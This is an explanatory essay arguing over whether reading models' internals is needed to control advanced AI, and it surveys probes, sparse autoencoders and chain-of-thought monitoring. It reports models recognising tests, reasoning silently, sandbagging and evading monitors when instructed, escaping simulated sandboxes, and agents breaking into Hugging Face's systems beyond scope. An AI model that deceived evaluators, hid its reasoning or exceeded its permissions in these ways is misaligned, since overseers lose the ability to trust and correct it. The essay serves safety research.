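# Interpretability in training and deployment as a requirement for controlling advanced AI

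## What reading a model's internals means, and what control requires

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally, rather than what it outputs. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, outputs text, and its internals are a very large collection of numbers. Researchers have mostly studied these numbers in models that had already been trained. Some people who work on AI safety argue that humans can keep control of advanced AI only if developers also read a model's internals during training and while the model is in use. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "control" means.

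### From input to output

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example input "So long and thanks for". Its example model assigns a probability to each possible next token: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. Language models write everything this way, including computer code and plans.

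To get from the input to the probabilities, the model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, the attention part of each layer copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of a later one, so the vector for "for" can carry information about "thanks". The feedforward part then works on each token's vector separately. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe each token's vector as a stream running through the network, to which every layer adds its results. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities from the final token's vector.

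A model's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and they differ with every input. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies them by, and they stay fixed once training ends. Together, these are the model's internals. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-sized model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion weights and 64 layers, each of which produces 5,120 numbers per token. If each word is one token, the five-word phrase above produces about 1.6 million activations, counting only the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

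A developer can print any of these numbers, which is called white-box access. A customer who uses a closed model through a website has only black-box access, meaning they see just the inputs and outputs. But the numbers come without labels, and reading the program that produces them does little to explain them. In *microgpt* (2026), Andrej Karpathy trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, and describes everything beyond those lines as a matter of efficiency. A programmer can follow every line of such code and still not know what a trained model's weights do.

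### What training changes

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights so that the correct tokens would have been more probable. The measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

L = −log p(correct token)

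Karpathy's small example has 27 possible tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of about 3.3. Karpathy reports that the loss falls to about 2.37 after 1,000 steps. At that loss, the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 9%, compared with 4% for random guessing.

To find the adjustment, the program computes the gradient ∂L/∂w for each weight w, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

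w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Real training programs use refinements of the same basic rule. The larger Olmo 3 model went through 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text in batches of about 8 million tokens, so its 32 billion weights were updated roughly 650,000 times.

The loss depends only on the output, so two sets of weights that give the same probabilities for different reasons have the same loss. Developers can therefore design the training process without understanding the mechanisms it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) states that this is the situation in almost all cases.

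Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the usual order. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then train it on pairs of its own answers, each marked with the one people preferred. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts with higher scores, called rewards, more likely.

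In that last stage, in one experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model writes 16 answers to each problem. The program subtracts the problem's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right for every problem in the batch. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes every token of the right answers more probable, including any reasoning the model wrote before its final answer.

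Here too, the reward need not depend on how the model reached its answer. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models that write out their reasoning about a chess puzzle and then play a line of moves. The reward is 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise, so a correct line earns a 1 even if the reasoning behind it is muddled. Where no program can check the answer, developers often use another model as the judge, and *What Broke & Why* warns that such judges can be "flattered, padded, and fooled". Earning a high score through a shortcut the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

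### After training, during training, and in use

Many methods presented as explaining models don't describe what happens inside them. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) reserves "interpretability" for human understanding of a model's internal behaviour, and uses "explainability" more loosely for any readable justification of an output, whether or not it matches the computation. The paper cites a case in which researchers built a model that based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, and got SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, to attribute them to something harmless such as age.

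Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. They write about mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal parts that cause a behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin give a simple example, an attention component that links the object of a sentence to its verb. Finding dishonesty or a hidden aim is much harder, and researchers use tools such as probes and autoencoders to look for such patterns in the activations.

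People can read a model's internals at three points in its lifecycle, and at each point they can report what they find, correct the model or block something.

| When | What people read | Report | Correct | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | The finished model, on inputs that the auditors choose | Tell those who decide on release | Retrain the model or edit its weights | Withhold the model |
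| During training | Saved copies of the model, or its activations on training examples | Record what each stage of training taught | Change the data or the reward | Halt the run |
| In use | Activations on a live request | Alert a human reviewer | Alter the activations as the model runs | Refuse the request or stop the action |

Most research belongs in the top row. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, objects to this in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), because a structure that looks important in a finished model may be a leftover from early training. Some image classifiers, for instance, develop neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers intervened during training to keep such neurons from forming. Studies of this kind need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights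 that developers save during training, and Saphra says companies rarely share them. Olmo 3 is an exception, with all its intermediate checkpoints public. They come from about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training, so someone could watch a model form over a period of weeks.

If a reading of a model's internals affects the reward during training, training can lower the penalty either by removing the fault or by changing the model so that the instrument no longer detects it. Merely observing the model doesn't create this risk. An audit after training is safer than using the reading in the reward, but it isn't completely safe, because developers who retrain every time a model fails and release the first one that passes are also selecting for models that pass.

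### Knowing, stopping and changing

Controlling an AI system means knowing what it is doing, being able to stop it, and being able to change what it does, and each of these has different requirements.

An operator can shut down a model or revoke its passwords without understanding its internals. Deciding when to do so is harder because it depends on understanding the model.

Post-training routinely changes a model's behaviour using only its outputs, so changing a model does not strictly require reading its internals. Internals become important when a developer wants to change one thing and leave the rest as it was. Sengupta and colleagues cite work that suppressed toxic or biased output by editing the responsible components while preserving the model's other abilities. Internals also matter after a change, when someone has to establish whether the model itself has changed or only its answers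 on the training examples.

The case for reading a model's internals is strongest for knowing what the model is doing and why, rather than for changing or stopping it. A log of the model's actions may be all an operator needs to know what it did, but a log does not directly show why the model did it or what it would do in a new situation. Suppose two models behave identically on every test, one because it has the aims its developers intended and the other because it recognises tests. Their answers on those tests cannot distinguish them. Their activations might, given a method that reads them correctly, but such a method is still far from assured. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's goals monitoring models for dangerous cognition, predicting how they will act in new situations, and modifying their mechanisms. The first two goals concern knowing and the third concerns changing, and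 the list includes no goal of stopping a model.

### Three versions of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that people cannot control advanced AI without interpretability. Sengupta and colleagues take this view when they call internal transparency a "basic requirement" for aligned systems, meaning systems that act in line with human intentions. They also grant that mechanistic interpretability cannot solve alignment alone, which is compatible with its being necessary.

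A more moderate version treats interpretability as one useful layer of protection among several. Sharkey and colleagues write that understanding a model's mechanisms would permit "better human control", which allows for some control without it. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) divides the tools into "behavioral science", the study and shaping of what AI systems do, and "transparency tools", which deal with their internal cognition. Interpretability is one transparency tool. Another is building an agent from black-box components whose communication with each other people can follow, which doesn't require reading activations.

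The third version is that control does not need interpretability, because testing models, restricting what they can do, and supervising their work will suffice. Carlsmith does not go that far, but he stresses how powerful behavioural study could become, especially with large amounts of AI labour to carry it out. Anyone defending the third version would want to start with that point.

The same evidence can support one of these versions more than another. When an interpretability method catches a fault, that supports the view that interpretability is a useful layer. It does little to show that interpretability is necessary, because methods that don't look inside the model might have caught the same fault. Evidence of necessity would be a fault that matters and that every outside method misses. If reading internals is necessary and the methods for doing so do not work, then people cannot yet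 control advanced AI. The failure of those methods would not show that people can manage without them.

### Olah's and Hubinger's early proposals

Chris Olah was among the first to present interpretability as a tool for safety. The best-known early account of his case is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, who then headed an interpretability team at OpenAI, and presents it as his own interpretation. Olah's main argument was that interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", or second try, because they can inspect a model before release and, if it has learned the wrong thing, discard it and start again. To test whether inspection was reliable, Olah's team played an auditing game. One researcher tampered with a network, for example so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and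 a cat as rifles, and another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

Olah also hoped that engineers who understood why their models worked would design them deliberately, as bridge builders analyse a structure before building it. More speculatively, he imagined people using a network as a "microscope", studying what it had learned about the world without ever letting it act. He also proposed giving a model feedback on how it reached its answer as well as on the answer itself. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which he co-wrote, had already warned that a model under pressure to look right in the interface may end up fooling the people who use it. Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would grow clearer, and harder again beyond it, as those concepts became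 alien. If he was right, interpretability would work least well on systems that exceed human ability, which are the ones that worry people most.

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* appeared in 2022, three years before *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hubinger calls for tools that go beyond inspection and give insight into models "as we are training them". Without such tools, he argues, developers cannot see how their choices affect a model's internal structure and have to get it right on the first try, which he doubts humanity can do. He calls transparency the "least replaceable necessary condition" for a good outcome.

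The post sets out eight levels of ability. Best-case transparency means explaining some chosen part of a model, such as what one attention component does. Worst-case transparency means settling whether a property exists anywhere in the model. The first six levels pair each kind of transparency with three abilities: inspecting a finished model, following how training produced it, and keeping the tools accurate when developers train on their readings. The last two levels are the worst-case versions of the second and third abilities for a model that is trying to evade the tools. To illustrate the third ability, Hubinger imagines a model that cares about gold coins and is penalised whenever developers' tools detect this. If the tools are good enough, the model stops caring about gold coins. Otherwise it still cares, but the tools no longer show it.

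Hubinger thought alignment would be "solidly within reach" at the sixth level, where worst-case tools remain reliable under training but work only on models that are not deceptive. Developers could use such tools to train away something that deception requires, perhaps planning far ahead, before any deception arose. He acknowledged that the plan fails if a model can become deceptive in some other way. He also noted that at the levels just below, a tool that works only on honest models cannot establish that a model is honest, so its users do not know when to trust it. In 2022, he judged that progress on tools that remain reliable under training was "essentially nonexistent", even in the best case.

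## Why a model's behaviour and written reasoning may not be enough

Hubinger was writing for other safety researchers. In April 2025 Amodei made a similar case to a wider public, in an essay about a race between AI systems' capabilities and people's understanding of them. He borrows Olah's idea that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for a model's growth, much as a gardener picks a species and puts up a trellis, but they struggle to predict how the model will behave or to rule out unwanted behaviour.

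Written out as premises, the argument from this gap runs as follows:

1. AI systems' abilities are growing faster than people's understanding of how the systems work.
2. Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour in tests.
3. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.
4. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, shows only part of its computation.
5. Controlling a powerful AI system requires knowing more about it than its behaviour and written reasoning reveal.

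The conclusion is that controlling advanced AI also requires reading models' internals. The point about written reasoning has become more pressing since Amodei's essay, because developers rely on that reasoning to monitor their models and now report that they learn less from it.

### Amodei's race and the 2027 target

Amodei compares the tool people need to an MRI scanner. A "brain scan" of a model would have a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Developers would scan a model to diagnose a problem, treat it, and scan again to check progress, as doctors do with an MRI.

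In an April 2025 essay, Amodei bet "strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both guesses are right, the powerful systems could come at least two years before interpretability reaches this point. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (patterns in the activations that stand for concepts) in a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By that estimate, they had found about 3% at most.

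Anthropic also set a nearer goal, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If that means before 2027 begins, the deadline is less than a month away. The best recent indication of progress comes from Hubinger, who now leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, quote a September 2026 post in which Hubinger wrote that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Hubinger added that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. This is one employee's remark and not a progress report, but someone who had tools that reliably found most problems would be unlikely to write it. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence. The premise that models' abilities are growing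 faster than our understanding of them looks sound.

Amodei argues against requiring such scans by law while the method is immature, because nobody yet knows what companies should be required to do. He proposes instead that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also favours limits on chip exports to China, arguing that a one- or two-year lead for democracies would leave time for interpretability to catch up with model capabilities. He adds that the race between the two is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since every advance in interpretability helps people find some problems.

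### What tests can establish

Amodei's reason for distrusting behaviour applies particularly to deception. Amodei compares looking for a deceptive model by talking to it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. The comparison is weaker for other faults. There is no reason to expect a model to hide careless arithmetic errors, so its error rate on realistic tests should be close to its error rate in use. Different processes can produce the same behaviour in any model, but this makes tests least reliable when one of those processes would favour looking good in a test.

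OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer document on the model's safety, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the good results against the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring and the signs that the model recognised tests.

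Signs that models suspect they are being tested are now common. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs on leading models before their release. In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of its runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade outlet Forkast.

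A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. OpenAI's system card uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show. A model that notes it is probably in a test and then does the task as usual is only metagaming, and its result may still be a fair sample of its behaviour. There is less evidence that models change their behaviour, but 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. OpenAI also counts metagaming only where the model puts it into words, so its measurements would miss a model that recognised a test without writing so.

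### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Developers train current models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it. Reading it has been useful because a model can do only a limited number of computational steps in a row between one token and the next, when its activations pass through a fixed number of layers (64 in Olmo 3). For a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful plan needs many steps, some of it should appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls monitoring this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. It recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other methods, while granting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

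How much protection we get from reading a model's written reasoning depends on how much the model can do without writing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an observer can judge, from a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence, what it is doing and whether that is what people intended. To measure one part of monitorability, AISI's researchers had models solve mathematics problems without any written working. They rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技, while the earlier models in the test solved problems of about 6 minutes at most.

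Redwood Research, a safety research group outside AISI, went beyond mathematics in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing models on 43 sets of tasks without any chain of thought. It measured the 50% time horizon, the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, this was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, going from 3 minutes to 24 would take three years.

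A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, tested Astra, which was released in September 2026, on 37 of these sets and estimated its time horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier study used data up to April 2026, and its median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The estimate for Astra is rough, and it is worth seeing why. The method fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer for people. With the fitted values for Astra, the curve is approximately

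p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.55)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. But Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. Fitted to the real short-answer data alone, the curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes, with enormous uncertainty. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which brought h down to about 19 minutes. With that value the curve still predicts a 20% success rate on four-hour tasks, where the imaginary sets assume zero, so it fits its own assumptions loosely. One critic in the discussion below the post doubted that Astra would fail every long task. This critic preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be somewhere above 8 minutes.

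The raw scores are easier to trust than the horizon. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. It scored 100% on a test of causal reasoning, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 1%. It scored much lower on crosswords (24%) and sudoku (31%), so its ability to reason without writing varies between tasks in a way that a single horizon in minutes can't show.

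In a smaller but more directly relevant experiment, the same researchers added a line of filler after each question, made up only of the numbers from 1 upwards. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute. The model evidently used them, while a person reading the text would see only a list of numbers. This strongly supports the premise that text shows only part of a model's computation.

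A model can also obscure its reasoning by controlling what it writes. AISI's researchers explicitly told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, the report has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Recent models also escaped simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) undetected more often than earlier ones when the monitor saw only their actions.

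OpenAI found similar results in its own tests. Its safety overview reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can deliberately underperform in a test without being detected by the monitor. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning, and infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of these results again come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, so they show that Astra can do this but not whether it would do so unprompted.

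Commenters on the time horizon estimate disagreed about whether half an hour of unwritten reasoning is enough to be dangerous. One argued that even four minutes would let a person consider whether to escape and which actions would look harmless, and that a model on a long task can have such thoughts repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for serious long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, provided that AI companies are competent and the model did not hold back in the test. This commenter doubted both conditions and was more worried by the trend than by the present figure.

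### Why the trend is likely to continue

The causes are mostly things that developers do to make models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect two measurable abilities, solving problems without a chain of thought and controlling what the chain of thought contains.

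The first ability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss from pretraining:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. Karpathy's small model, with a loss of 2.37, has a perplexity of about 10.7, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10.7 equally likely tokens. Random guessing among its 27 tokens would give a perplexity of 27. Lower perplexity is what pretraining aims for, which means that ordinary progress in pretraining also makes written reasoning less necessary to the model. A post by draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

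Some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends activations through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. This adds computation without adding text. According to Forkast, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up such loops could make written reasoning impossible to monitor.

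Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, because a model that can reason silently might not use that ability to hide anything. They still conclude that the measures together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

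In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 interviews with experts at AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities, along with a literature review and AISI's own analysis. The report considers the oversight needed to audit a model before release, monitor it in operation and investigate incidents afterwards. It describes how the basis for all three was likely to erode unless someone intervened. By December, AISI's tests showed that many of the properties that oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated", according to Taylor and colleagues.

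Current systems also mostly store their memories and communicate with one another in words, which people can read. Later systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. People would then have no text showing what a system remembered, and reading its internals would be the only direct way to find out.

### What written reasoning still catches

None of this makes written reasoning useless. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. The study scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

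score = (share of bad cases caught) × (share of harmless cases passed)

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and passes 95% of harmless ones scores about 0.86, and one that flags everything scores 0. By this kind of measure, leading models at the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. This fits AISI's view that monitoring remains useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. The most serious harms might well be of that kind.

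In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, given a coding benchmark to solve, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VandeHei and Allen report that one agent had written that this was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue because others were doing it. Investigators could read the motive in plain English without examining the model's activations. But this shows only that a model sometimes writes down its motive, and nobody can count how often a model had one and left it out.

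OpenAI's response to the decline in monitorability is that the model's own good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring is a further layer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor but better aligned, so it may be safer on balance. However, the evidence for better alignment comes largely from the methods that are getting weaker. Astra drew half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but it is also better at keeping incriminating content out of its reasoning. This could explain some of the drop in flags, and it is impossible to tell how much from the flag count alone.

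The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and the first author of the 2025 paper on this "fragile opportunity", wrote after Astra's release that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". His remark suggests that the decline matters and that reading a model's activations is not yet an adequate replacement. OpenAI's safety overview also calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The premises about tests and written reasoning therefore support the claim that people are losing evidence, but they don't establish whether people can replace that evidence by studying a model's internals.

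### Control without full understanding

The premise about control is the easiest to dispute. People control many things that they do not understand in detail. Amodei concedes this in a footnote to the passage on growing AI, which says that people understand, and sometimes control, systems such as economies, snowflakes, human evolution and brain development "at the level of principles but not in detail". Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Employers cannot read their staff's thoughts, but they trust them with money and secrets by relying on references, audits and locked doors. Developers can likewise assume that a model is untrustworthy and, without reading its internals, design safeguards that limit and check what it does, so that its motives matter less.

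These examples are good evidence that control does not require complete understanding, but they are less help in deciding how much understanding is needed to control an advanced AI system. Aspirin cannot recognise a clinical trial and act differently in it, so doctors could learn what they needed from its effects. They could also learn from many patients over many years, and their mistakes, though serious for individuals, did not harm everyone at once. An economy is a closer comparison because people react to attempts to steer it. A rule that worked in the past can fail once people expect it, which is one reason governments control economies so imperfectly.

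Employees are the closest comparison, since they too can recognise a test and conceal a motive. But employers can draw on long experience of people, and usually have time to notice when something is wrong. Redwood Research suggests that this experience may carry over less well to models that reason without writing. Their reasoning would not have to pass through language learned from human text, so it might drift further from human patterns of thought, become harder to understand and be more likely to involve scheming. If so, people would judge such a model less accurately from its behaviour than they would a new colleague. This is a conjecture, and Redwood's time horizons do not test it.

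The comparisons do show that the need to understand a system grows with the stakes and with how much freedom the system has. A model that drafts emails for a person to check can be opaque without much harm, but people have to take far more on trust when a model runs other agents for days with access to a company's servers.

Even if all these premises are true, people could decline to build or use the most capable AI systems until they can tell what those systems are doing. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) state the principle in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare: "Advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability." They begin with the incidents of summer 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. Their concern is that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, because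 anyone assigning responsibility for an act like the false tip needs to establish what the system did and, often, why.

Activations would satisfy this principle if people could interpret them reliably, and so would written reasoning if it stayed complete enough to trust. Developers therefore have a reason to keep models' reasoning in words as well as a reason to pay for interpretability. But the falling perplexity that makes models more capable also helps them reason without writing, so a developer who insisted on readable reasoning might have to give up some capability or wait longer for it, while competitors who did not insist went ahead.

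## How activations are turned into evidence

A model's activations could supply some of the evidence that its written reasoning no longer gives, if people can interpret them. Interpreting them requires a tool that turns thousands of numbers into a claim, such as "the model suspects it is being tested", and a way to check that claim. With some tools, the researcher chooses beforehand which concept to look for. Others return concepts that nobody specified, which helps an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong but makes the results harder to check.

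### Probes

The simplest instrument is the linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property from an activation vector h, taken at one layer and one token. To build one, a researcher collects texts with known answers, say a thousand honest statements and a thousand lies, runs the model on them and saves the activations. The probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

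Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model.

Suppose a layer produced three numbers per token, and training had produced w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and b = −1.5. For the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.6. Adding b gives 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the probe's estimate of the chance of a lie is 75%. For h = (0.5, 1, 0.5), the same arithmetic gives 29%. A probe for one layer of Olmo 3 would need 5,120 weights and a constant, so running it would take almost no computation compared with running the model's 32 billion weights.

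The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. This works when the model represents a property along roughly one direction, but a linear probe can miss properties that the model encodes in more complex ways. A probe can also learn the wrong property. If the lies in the training set happen to be shorter than the honest statements, a probe that detects short sentences will score well, and its output will not reveal the mistake.

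A long answer raises a further problem, because a lie may take up only a few of its tokens. Suppose w · h is 8 at one token of a 200-token answer and −2 at all the others, with b = 0. Averaging over the tokens gives −1.95, and p comes out at 0.12. An attention probe instead learns which tokens to weigh:

p = σ(Σₜ aₜ (w · hₜ) + b), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

The vector q, which the probe also learns, scores how relevant each token is, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. If the telling token receives a weight of 0.9, p rises above 0.99. But a probe with more freedom can more easily come to rely on incidental words in its training texts.

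### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. An alternative is to inspect a network's neurons, the individual units in its feedforward parts, and see what each one responds to. But many neurons in language models respond to several patterns with different meanings, as *NeuronScope* (2026) describes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of neurons with a single meaning and of concepts spread over many neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in its activations, one for each concept.

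A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation h, computes a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

f = max(0, W₁h + c), ĥ = W₂f + d

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a cost for using features:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The number λ controls how strongly training favors sparsity. As a rough illustration, suppose λ = 1 and the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Recording a concept of true strength s at strength f then adds (s − f)² + f to the loss, which is lowest at f = s − 0.5, or at zero if s is below 0.5. A concept of strength 3 is therefore recorded at 2.5, while one of strength 0.4 disappears. Later designs reduce this shrinkage, but any preference for few features will tend to leave something out.

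The output lists the active features and their strengths but doesn't label them. A person or another model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it stands for. In an early demonstration, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much easier to interpret.

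It has been hard to tell how good these decompositions are. Researchers commonly report how much of the variation in the activations an autoencoder reproduces. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, StefanHex had at first taken this as fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, since an autoencoder can compress 512 dimensions into about 100 active features. After a weekend experiment comparing autoencoders with simple clustering, StefanHex concluded that the result counted neither for nor against them. Another common test puts the rebuilt activations back into the model and measures how much its prediction loss rises. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that an autoencoder that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is also far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements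 are the hardest for a model to learn. Graphs on an ordinary scale hide this difference.

In March 2025, János Kramár and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were missing from its training data. A probe restricted to a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on similar new prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected a classifier built from readable features to work better in new situations. Attempts to use the features to make models forget particular knowledge also went poorly, and the team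 cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

The result weakens the claim that sparse autoencoders give a faithful and fairly complete list of a model's concepts, since the features lost some of the information about harmful intent that was in the activations. It matters less for exploration, because linear probes are better at finding something only when a researcher can already name it and supply examples, which auditors often cannot do. Anthropic was still developing variants in June 2026, when Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called sparse autoencoders a "valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates*.

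### Putting activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method for describing activations in ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, both starting as copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. If it succeeds, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

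Both are trying to make the same quantity small:

error = ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation

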